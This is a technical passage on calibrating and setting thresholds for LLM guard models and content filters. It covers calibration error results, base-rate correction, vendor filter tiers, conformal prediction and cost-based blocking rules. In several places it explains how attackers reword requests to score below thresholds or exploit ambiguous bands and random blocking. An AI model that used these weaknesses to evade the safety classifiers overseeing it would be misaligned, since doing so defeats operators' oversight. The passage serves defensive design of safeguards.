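Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine openly available guard models on 12 public datasets of prompts and responses. For the six models that could classify prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, the nine models ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

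Classifiers that performed well were not always well calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that a single word could change a score sharply. Llama Guard gave a 75.5% probability of "safe" to a prompt that contained only a space, but 18.2% when the word "unsafe" replaced the space. They also had Llama Guard judge a blank response, which can't be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was 62% after a safe prompt and 29% after an unsafe one, so the score depended partly on the prompt even though the model was supposed to judge the response.

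Temperature scaling improved calibration only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the rest, because an operator often has no labelled examples of the traffic a guard model will face. On responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine models, by at most about three percentage points. The ninth, MD-Judge, had been the best calibrated, but its average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

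More recent results for temperature scaling look much better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The best-fitting temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves closely resembled each other. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on unfamiliar datasets, which is closer to deploying a classifier to new users. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a temperature works well on data similar to the data used to fit it and is unreliable on other data.

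Newer guard models are not reliably better calibrated than older ones. Lek and colleagues compared 13, including LLaDA-Guard, which they developed themselves. These are the averages for six of them over seven datasets:

| Guard model | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
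| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 |

Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than ECE does. A wrong verdict adds 0.9 to the total loss at 60% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9% confidence. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high. This suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some errors with extreme confidence, which no default for uncertain cases can catch.

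An average ECE can also hide large differences between datasets. Granite Guardian's ECE was 5% on one set of responses and 65% on a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Hu found a similar gap between harmful and benign items within a single test. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that flagged 85% of benign items, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. Since nearly all real traffic is benign, OLMo would probably look well calibrated in deployment, although it missed 54% of the harmful items in the test.

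A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be useless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that labels every request "safe" with 99.99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every harmful request. An operator therefore needs the false-negative rate as well as the ECE, and should measure calibration separately on harmful and benign cases.

Scores also have to vary enough for a threshold to separate one request from another. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that gives only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. With its false-positive rate limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. This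 is probably because once a model has written an argument that ends in "unsafe", the verdict follows almost automatically, however close the case was. Reasoning doesn't always hurt calibration, though. Hu measured an ECE of 11% for a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 37% for the original.

Another approach is to train a guard model on probabilities from the start. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a model that reads the beginning of a chatbot's response and estimates the chance that the rest will be unsafe. To create the training data, its developers had the chatbot continue each opening many times and estimated how often the result was unsafe. A borderline opening might then have a target of 0.4 instead of the usual label of safe or unsafe. This works for uncertainty about what the chatbot will write next, but it can't determine whether the person asking about the router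 owns it.

### Correcting for how rare harm is

Half of Hu's items were harmful, so a temperature fitted on them gives probabilities calibrated for traffic that is half harmful. Almost no operator has traffic like that.

A score reflects how much more a request resembles the harmful training examples than the benign ones, and also how common harmful examples were in training. If only the second of these changes, an operator can correct the score with Bayes' rule. The operator converts the score to odds, multiplies by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, and converts the result back to a probability:

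corrected odds = original odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Prior odds are the number of harmful requests for each benign one. Suppose a classifier gives a request a score of 0.9, and half of its training data was harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the prior odds in training were 1. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the new prior odds are 1/9,999. Multiplying 9 by the ratio of new to old prior odds gives corrected odds of 9/9,999, or about 0.0009, so the probability of harm is about 0.09%. If the system blocks requests with this score, it blocks about 1,100 benign ones for each harmful one. The score is still informative, since the request is about nine times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

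| Score, trained on half-harmful data | If 1 request in 100 is harmful | If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of harm and a score of 0.9999 to an even chance. A log that rounds scores to two decimal places loses this distinction, and a guard model that puts nearly all its scores at 0 or 1 doesn't provide it in the first place.

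LLaDA-Guard explicitly assumes that the labels "unsafe" and "safe" are equally common. It estimates how well each label explains the text, takes the difference between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, and converts it to a probability. An operator could add the logarithm of the real prior odds to this difference before converting it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this means subtracting about 9.2.

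Temperature scaling can't replace the base-rate correction, because it only changes how far each score lies from 0.5. The correction shifts all scores in the same direction and can move them across 0.5. An operator who needs both should fit the temperature first, on data with the same share of harmful examples as the training set, and then apply the correction.

The correction assumes that harmful and benign requests in deployment resemble the training examples of each kind, which isn't quite true. Developers often train guard models on benign requests chosen to look suspicious, whereas most real requests are plainly harmless. If ordinary requests rarely score 0.9, a score of 0.9 is stronger evidence of harm than the formula implies, and the true probability is above 0.09%. Attackers cause the opposite problem by rewording harmful requests until they score low. The base rate is also usually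 an estimate, and if it is ten times too low, the corrected probability will be nearly ten times too low. The formula shows that a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm, but an operator still needs labelled examples from real traffic to find the actual probability.

The base rate can also differ between groups of users. If one request in 100 is harmful among accounts with earlier violations, a request from one of those accounts that scores 0.9 has an 8.3% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.09% for the same request from an average account.

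### What "medium" means at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

A tier can describe how likely a request is to be harmful or how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* guide for the Gemini API illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but the second describes something more severe.

Microsoft's filters rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity, as "safe", "low", "medium" or "high", and Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. Amazon's levels instead measure the probability that content belongs to a category, which Amazon calls confidence. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a statement classified as hate with "high" confidence is very likely to be hateful, however mild or extreme the hatred.

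Google's Gemini API blocks responses based only on the probability that they are harmful. Google's cloud service for businesses gives every response a probability score and a severity score, each with four levels from "negligible" to "high", according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. If a developer sets a threshold through the programming interface, the service by default blocks a response when either score reaches it. If the developer sets the same threshold on the website, the service uses only the probability score. Google's older *SafetySetting* reference page, which Google no longer updates, gives probability as the default for the programming interface too.

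The names of the settings are another source of confusion:

| Service | What the levels measure | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting that still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | "Low" | "High" |
| Amazon Bedrock | Probability | "High" | "Low" |
| Gemini API | Probability | "Block most" | "Block few" |
| Google Cloud, programming interface | Probability or severity | "Block low and above" | "Block only high" |

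Microsoft's setting specifies the lowest severity level that the filter catches, whereas Amazon's specifies the strength of the filter. A developer who moves from Amazon to Microsoft and keeps the setting on "High" goes from the strictest filter to the most lenient. A Microsoft page from 2026 wrongly describes the setting that flags everything from low severity upwards as the "least restrictive", although it flags the most content. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* correctly called the same configuration the strictest.

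Filter settings with the same name may still produce different results. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Microsoft's filter lets that sentence through on "Medium". Amazon has a separate category for insults, and a classifier could be very sure that the sentence is one, so Amazon's filter would probably block it on "Medium".

Only levels based on probability show when the classifier is unsure, which is when the default applies. On Amazon's scale, "medium" covers ambiguous cases, so a developer who allows them fails open and one who blocks them fails closed. On Microsoft's scale, "medium" means moderately severe content, regardless of how sure the classifier was. A developer who receives only that level can choose how much harm to tolerate but not what happens when the classifier is unsure.

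Google's combined rule lets developers fail closed specifically on severe harms. Taken literally, "block medium and above" stops a response that could cause severe harm, even if the probability of harm is negligible. That makes sense for instructions that could kill many people, but less sense for a rude joke. How much weight probability should get relative to severity depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so many developers don't face this question. Its protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

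### Learning where to cut

An operator could place the boundaries between tiers by hand. If people have already sorted examples into tiers, a cumulative-link model can learn the boundaries from them. The model gives each request a risk value r on an unlimited scale and learns an ordered series of cut points c₁, c₂ and so on. The probability that a request belongs to tier k or a lower one is

P(tier ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − c_k))

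For example, a classifier might have four tiers, "none", "low", "medium" and "high", with cut points at 0, 2 and 4. For a request with r = 2.5, the formula gives a probability of 8% for "none", 38% for "low" or below, and 82% for "medium" or below. Subtracting each figure from the next, with 100% as the last, gives probabilities of 8% for "none", 30% for "low", 44% for "medium" and 18% for "high".

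Training adjusts the risk values and the cut points together to make the human labels as probable as possible. The cut points therefore reflect both the labellers' idea of "medium" and how many examples of each tier the developer put in the training set. Suppose each tier made up a quarter of the training data, while real traffic is 97% none, 2% low, 0.9% medium and 0.1% high. As with two classes, the correction multiplies each tier's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to total 100%. The example request is now 88% none, 7% low, 5% medium and 0.2% high, so its most probable tier has changed from "medium" to "none".

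A cumulative-link model also assumes that risk lies on a single scale. A question about growing a pathogen may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, so it belongs in "none" or "high" and rarely in between. With evenly spaced cut points like these, the model can't split most of its probability between the two ends, and it tends to predict "medium". The request then gets a moderate safeguard that may frustrate the researcher without stopping the attacker.

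### Counting errors upwards and downwards

The simplest way for an operator to check a set of tiers is to have experts label a random sample of requests from each one and see whether the share of harmful requests rises from one tier to the next. If the share is the same in "low" and "medium", there is no reason to treat those tiers differently.

A confusion matrix gives more detail. In this invented example, experts have assigned the correct tier to 1,000 requests:

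| Correct tier | System says none | System says low | System says medium | System says high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 700 |
| Low | 40 | 110 | 25 | 5 | 180 |
| Medium | 8 | 22 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

The system assigns the correct tier to 816 requests. It places 100 too high (over-tiering) and 84 too low (under-tiering), so it leans slightly towards caution. If "harmful" means that the correct tier is medium or high, the observed harm rate rises from 1.6% in the system's "none" tier to 14% in "low", 61% in "medium" and 76% in "high".

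These figures look fairly good, but the bottom row is poor. Of the 30 requests that belong in "high", the system puts 14 (47%) too low, including three in "none", compared with 8.4% of all requests. Because the most dangerous requests are so few, these errors hardly affect the overall accuracy.

Weighted kappa is a common way to summarise such a matrix in one number. It gives larger mistakes more weight and compares the weighted total with what chance would produce. With quadratic weights, a mistake's weight is the square of its distance in tiers, so a mistake of one tier counts as 1, two as 4 and three as 9. The weighted total for the mistakes above is 150 + 112 + 54 = 316. If the system had assigned requests at random while keeping the number in each tier the same, the expected total would have been about 1,251. Kappa is 1 − 316/1,251, or 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than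 chance.

Kappa weighs over-tiering and under-tiering equally. It stays at 0.75 when the rows and columns are swapped, which turns every over-tiering into an under-tiering of the same size. But under-tiering sends a dangerous request to a weak safeguard, while over-tiering inconveniences someone who asked a harmless question. An operator should count the two errors separately and report them for each correct tier.

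Kappa also ignores how sure the system was, which the ranked probability score takes into account. For each boundary between tiers, the score compares the predicted probability that the request lies at or below the boundary with the truth, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It then adds up the squared differences, so lower is better. The request from the cumulative-link example has predicted probabilities of 0.08, 0.38 and 0.82 at the three boundaries. Its score is 0.18 if the correct tier is "medium", 0.82 if it is "high" and 1.27 if it is "none". The score penalises probability more the further it lies from the correct tier but, like kappa, doesn't distinguish between caution and laxity.

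### Acting on a set of plausible tiers

When the evidence is unclear between tiers, a system can return more than one. Conformal prediction chooses the set of tiers so that it contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate, say 90%. The ordinal version used here returns only neighbouring tiers, such as "low or medium".

The system starts with the most probable tier, then repeatedly adds the more probable neighbouring tier and keeps a running total of the probabilities. For the request with 8% none, 30% low, 44% medium and 18% high, it starts with "medium" at 44%. Adding "low" brings the total to 74%, adding "high" brings it to 92%, and adding "none" brings it to 100%.

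To decide where to stop, the developer runs the same procedure on labelled requests not used in training and records the total at which each request's correct tier joins the set. With 999 labelled requests and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest of these totals. In general, with n requests and a permitted error rate of α, it is the total at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new request, the system adds tiers while the total stays within the cut-off, and it always keeps the most probable tier. If the cut-off is 0.80, the example request gets "low or medium". If it is 0.95, the set also includes "high".

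The guarantee requires the new request to come from the same source as the 999 labelled ones. Its total is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct tier. The guarantee doesn't require well-calibrated probabilities. A poor classifier can have the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger, and a set of all four tiers always contains the correct one without helping to identify it.

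Acting on the highest tier in the set is a fail-closed rule. The system can under-tier a request only if the correct tier lies above the whole set, which happens at most 10% of the time. Acting on the lowest tier is a fail-open rule, and it limits over-tiering to 10% in the same way. For "low or medium", the system might send the request to a weaker model under the first rule and give the full answer with a warning under the second. An operator who cares only about under-tiering can calibrate just an upper limit on the tier. The whole 10% error allowance then goes to under-tiering, so the limit can often be lower than the top of a two-sided set.

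The guarantee no longer holds when new requests differ from the labelled ones. Attackers who learn which wordings get a low tier will send more of them, and a new product may bring in users with different questions. The guarantee also fails if the calibration set has too many harmful examples, because its mix of tiers then differs from that of real traffic. In each case, the system still returns sets that look as trustworthy as before.

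Even when the guarantee holds, 90% is an average over all requests. In the confusion matrix above, only 3% of requests belong in "high". A system could leave "high" out of the set for all of them and still reach 97% coverage. Coverage may also be lower than 90% in the ambiguous band, where the default applies.

To cover rare tiers, developers can calibrate each tier separately, so that the set contains "high" for at least 90% of the requests that belong there. This guarantee holds even if the tiers become more or less common, provided that the requests within each tier still look the same. A useful cut-off for 90% coverage requires at least nine labelled requests from the tier, and 99% coverage requires at least 99. If one request in 10,000 belongs in "high", experts would have to read about 990,000 randomly chosen requests to find 99. Developers can search for likely cases or write their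 own, but the attacks they find or invent may be easier to recognise than the ones they miss.

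## Choosing a default from the costs of each error

With a calibrated score, an operator knows roughly how likely a request is to be harmful. Whether to allow the request also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do.

### When to block

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a benign one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Allowing is cheaper when

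p < B / (M + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to B, so the operator doesn't have to express either in dollars. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits.

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The system blocks a request with a 0.2% chance of being harmful, even though the request is almost certainly fine. Elkan describes a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is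 above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. By the same logic, an AI company needs a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about router passwords.

These thresholds are probabilities, and the raw scores they correspond to depend on how rare harm is. The last two columns below assume a classifier trained on half-harmful data and correct for the base rate:

| Cost of a miss relative to a wrong block | Block above this probability | Raw score if 1 request in 100 is harmful | Raw score if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
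|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.91 can therefore suit an operator who thinks misses are 10 times as bad as wrong blocks, or one who thinks they are 1,000 times as bad. When the classifier gives no score, p is the base rate.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A dataset of German loan applicants assigned a cost of 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted, though the bank has the same cash either way. For a safety classifier, a sensible baseline is what happens if the system refuses. M is then only the harm that the answer adds. If an attacker can get the same answer from a search engine or another chatbot, M is small even if the subject is alarming. Likewise, B is small if a benign user can easily get the answer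 elsewhere.

### Adding a third action

The system can also pass the request to a slower check. Suppose this check has a fixed cost c and is always correct. Checking then has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above c/M, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p is below 1 − c/B. The system should therefore allow requests with p below c/M, block those with p above 1 − c/B, and check the rest. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), where "reject" means declining to classify a case.

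If allowing a harmful request costs M = 1,000, blocking a harmless one costs B = 1, and a check costs c = 0.1, the system checks requests with a probability of harm between 0.01% and 90%. For example, allowing a request with a 0.05% chance of harm has an expected cost of 0.5, which is five times the cost of checking it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a symmetrical case, in which both errors cost 1 and a check costs 0.2, so the band runs from 20% to 80%.

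A third action isn't always worth having. In the example, no request justifies a check that costs more than MB/(M + B), or 0.999. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derives the rule for unequal costs and tests it on a diabetes dataset with seven sets of costs. Declining to classify a patient always cost 12.5. In four of the sets, a false alarm cost 25 and a missed case 50, and declining was never worthwhile because it also gave up the benefit of a correct diagnosis. When the errors cost eight times as much, the best rule left 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones unclassified. Tortorella chose the thresholds from measured error rates, which works even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

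Real checks make mistakes, which changes the answer a great deal. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) shows that the cost of deferring a decision has to include the expected cost of everything that happens afterwards. Suppose the check misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10% of benign ones. The lower limit rises from 0.01% to about 0.02%, and the upper limit falls from 90% to 1.6%. At a 50% chance of harm, blocking has an expected cost of 0.5, while using the check has an expected cost of about 25. An operator who sends every doubtful case to a fallible reviewer may therefore be sending many that the system should block outright.

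Designing the stages together may also help. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* that a classifier trained on all cases may be poorly suited to the small subset that a separately designed router sends it. They train the classifiers and the router jointly, counting both errors and the cost of each stage.

### When a weaker model is worth using

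Fallback has no fixed cost. A benign user gets a somewhat worse answer, and an attacker may still get some help. Suppose the weaker model would enable a share r of the harm that the stronger model would, and its lower quality costs a benign user d. The expected cost of fallback is prM + (1 − p)d. This is less than the cost of letting the stronger model answer when

p / (1 − p) > d / ((1 − r)M)

The left side is the odds of harm. If r is 1, the weaker model is just as useful to an attacker, so falling back to it is never worthwhile.

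Fallback also has to be better than a refusal, which it is when the odds of harm are below (B − d)/(rM). Both conditions can hold only if d/B is less than 1 − r. In other words, the share of the answer's value that a benign user loses has to be smaller than the share of the harm that the switch prevents. With M = 1,000, B = 1 and d = 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Share of harm the weaker model enables | Use fallback if the probability of harm is between |
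|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% and 100% |
| 1% | 0.01% and 8.3% |
| 20% | 0.013% and 0.45% |
| 50% | 0.02% and 0.18% |
| 90% or more | Never |

Below these ranges the stronger model should answer, and above them the system should refuse. Even a model that enables only 1% of the harm should not answer requests that have a 10% chance of being harmful. However, the fallback model may refuse the most blatantly harmful requests, which lowers r where p is highest.

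The value of r varies by task. It is below 1 in biology, where Anthropic considers Opus 5 less useful to an attacker than Fable 5. It was close to 1 for the bypass in the Amazon report, because weaker models could do the same work, so sending that request to Opus 4.8 prevents no harm. But the classifier may have to act before anyone knows what the answer would contain, so Anthropic has to consider the average r across everything the classifier flags, including tasks only Fable 5 can do.

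### Answering part of the question

The system can also keep the same model and withhold the dangerous details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to do this, using a method it calls safe completions. The paper tests two versions of a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3, an older OpenAI model trained to either answer or refuse, gave full instructions when the question read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, responded to the engineering version by withholding the specifications, pointing to fire-safety standards and offering to draft a checklist for suppliers.

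During training, one model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and another scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two. For example, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 and 1 beats both with a reward of 0.6. The formula contains no probability that the user is malicious, so the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. (If the user states a harmful aim, OpenAI's policy is still to refuse.)

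Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when prompts were dual-use and about equally safe when they were benign or malicious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the version trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Human reviewers considered 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

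The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts, and graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe answers about biology, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

A limited answer has its own r and d. For someone curious about how fireworks work, d is close to zero, but for a licensed pyrotechnician who needs the specifications, d is close to B because the answer is almost useless. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often present a malicious goal as coursework or security research and then push from general discussion towards specifics. The model still has to judge when an explanation has become detailed enough to help an attacker. Later work doesn't always abandon refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps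 the line between answering and refusing but tries to make the refusals more constructive.

### Mistakes that someone can undo

M and B should include only the damage that remains after any correction. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a database. If there is a recent backup, a wrongful deletion might be 10 times as bad as a needless block, so the agent can go ahead unless the chance of harm is above 9.1%. Without a backup, it might be 1,000 times as bad, which lowers the limit to 0.1%.

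A wrong block does less harm, so B is smaller, when someone can quickly reverse it, and this justifies blocking more. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies this to suspicious emails. Its system clears most emails automatically, sends more suspicious ones to an analyst and then to a specialist, and blocks the most suspicious without human review. These automatic blocks are reversible, so a company can release a wrongly blocked email an hour later, but it can't take back a password that an employee has typed into a fake login page. The argument is weaker for chatbots because a wrongly refused user often leaves, and nobody corrects the mistake.

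### Choosing without knowing the costs

Operators rarely know p, M or B precisely. Several methods need less information, but each needs something else in its place:

| Method | What the operator supplies | What it guarantees, and on what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Both costs and a range for p | The lowest possible worst-case expected cost, if the true p is in the range |
| Minimax regret | Both costs and a range for p | The smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice, if the true p is in the range |
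| Neyman–Pearson classification | A cap on one error rate and labelled examples | The true rate is below the cap with a chosen level of confidence, if new cases resemble the examples |
| Conformal risk control | A cap on an average loss and labelled examples | The expected loss is below the cap, if new cases resemble the examples |

Minimax and minimax regret can lead to different defaults. Suppose M is 1,000, B is 1, and the operator knows only that p is between 0 and 0.15%. Allowing has an expected cost of at most 1.5 and blocking at most 1, so blocking is the minimax choice. Regret is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice. The regret from allowing is largest when p is 0.15%, where allowing costs 1.5 and blocking costs about 1, a regret of about 0.5. The regret from blocking is largest when p is 0, where it is 1. Allowing is therefore the minimax regret choice. With only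 two choices, minimax regret favors allowing whenever the midpoint of the range, here 0.075%, is below the usual threshold of 0.1%.

Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, prefers minimax regret because it measures how much worse a decision could be due to lack of knowledge. But if p could be anything from 0 to 1, both methods block every request whenever M is greater than B. An operator therefore needs at least a rough upper limit on the base rate for either method to be very useful.

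Splitting cases between the two actions can sometimes reduce the maximum regret further, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains for medical treatments. In the example above, blocking a random third of the requests lowers the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.33. This is a bad idea for a safety classifier, because an attacker who sends the same request twice would get at least one through 89% of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) advises against random decisions for this reason.

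Neyman–Pearson classification caps one error rate and minimizes the other. Suppose an operator wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of harmful requests. The operator keeps 59 harmful examples out of training and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the true miss rate at that threshold were above 5%, the chance of all 59 scoring at least that high would be below 5%. For a cap α on the miss rate and a permitted chance of failure δ, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum number of examples as log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. With δ still at 5%, a 1% cap needs 299 examples and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995.

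A cap on an error rate offers protection that tuning for accuracy doesn't. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), one class becomes twice as common as the other. The most accurate threshold then misclassifies 25.7% of the rarer class, while the Neyman–Pearson threshold still misclassifies only 5%. If the rarer class is harmful requests, those are the errors an operator would most want to prevent. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that tuning a classifier until it meets the cap on a sample isn't enough, because its true error rate may well be higher.

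Conformal risk control can take severity into account. The operator gives each harmful request a severity from 0 to 1, which counts as a loss if the system allows the request. With 999 labelled requests and a cap of 0.01 on the expected loss, the operator chooses the most permissive threshold at which the sample losses total no more than 9. Adding the maximum loss of 1 for the unseen request brings the total to at most 10 out of 1,000, which meets the cap. The method requires that the loss never increase as the threshold gets stricter.

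This guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so a particular threshold may do worse. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stronger version that limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. With its standard bound and 95% confidence, however, an operator would need about 184 million labelled requests to certify that fewer than one allowed request in 10,000 is harmful, even if none of the labelled requests were harmful. Measuring the miss rate on a collection of known harmful requests is far more practical.

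Bista and colleagues tested a related conformal method that caps false positives, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. With an ordinarily tuned threshold, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test set and caught 93.8% of the spam and phishing. The conformal method reduced false positives to 0.8%, but the share of spam and phishing caught fell to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Both models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem on competition mathematics, where coarse statements of confidence left only a few usable settings.

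All of these caps depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones, which attackers try to prevent. Choosing a cap also still requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 3%. Per million requests, the system catches 4 more harmful ones and blocks about 25,000 more benign ones. An operator who accepts this is in effect treating a missed harm as at least 6,250 times as bad as a wrong block. It is worth working out this ratio before adopting a cap. Manski makes a related criticism of Neyman–Pearson testing, which limits how often an error happens without considering how much harm it does.

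If the system can defer cases, the operator can limit how many it defers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets separate limits for each class. This approach suits a company that can't estimate how harmful each type of error is but knows how many cases its reviewers can read in a day.

### When attackers try to look ambiguous

A request's ambiguity is informative, because the probability that an ambiguous request is harmful depends on who sends such requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 1% of benign requests and 5% of harmful ones fall in the ambiguous band. An ambiguous request then has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful, which is below the 0.1% threshold. If attackers learn to disguise their requests so that 50% of harmful ones fall in the band, and benign requests stay the same, the chance rises to about 0.5% and the system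 should block ambiguous requests.

Anthropic used this argument to justify its broad block on biology, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Blocking requests the classifier is uncertain about also gives attackers a reason to write requests that score just below the blocked range. A safety margin catches some of these attempts, but estimates of their number based on past data will be too low.

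The best reply is that legitimate experts also send ambiguous requests. A virologist, for example, may routinely ask about dangerous pathogens. If 40% of virologists' benign requests fall in the ambiguous band, compared with 50% of harmful requests, ambiguity is almost no evidence that a virologist's request is harmful. At the same base rate, the chance of harm is only about 0.0125%, so the system should allow the request. Virologists also lose more from a refusal than merely curious users do, which further raises the threshold for refusing.

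Both arguments are right, and the problem is that the two groups get the same score. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) studies decisions that ignore a relevant difference between two groups. The regret can be greatest when the average probability is exactly at the threshold and the two groups are at opposite extremes. A question that could come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme fits this description fairly well. Moving the threshold only changes which group gets the wrong treatment. Identity checks, such as those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes, can help tell the two groups apart.

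### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose differently

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both explained how they weigh false positives against misses, and they appear to disagree. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates:

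| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Flagging ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missing an attack | 5 |
| Flagging a harmless request that looks like an attack | 2 |

They explain that attacks are very rare and that they want to flag almost no ordinary requests, but can accept occasional flags on harmless security questions. Anthropic, by contrast, enlarged its safety margin for Fable 5 and knowingly blocked many benign requests.

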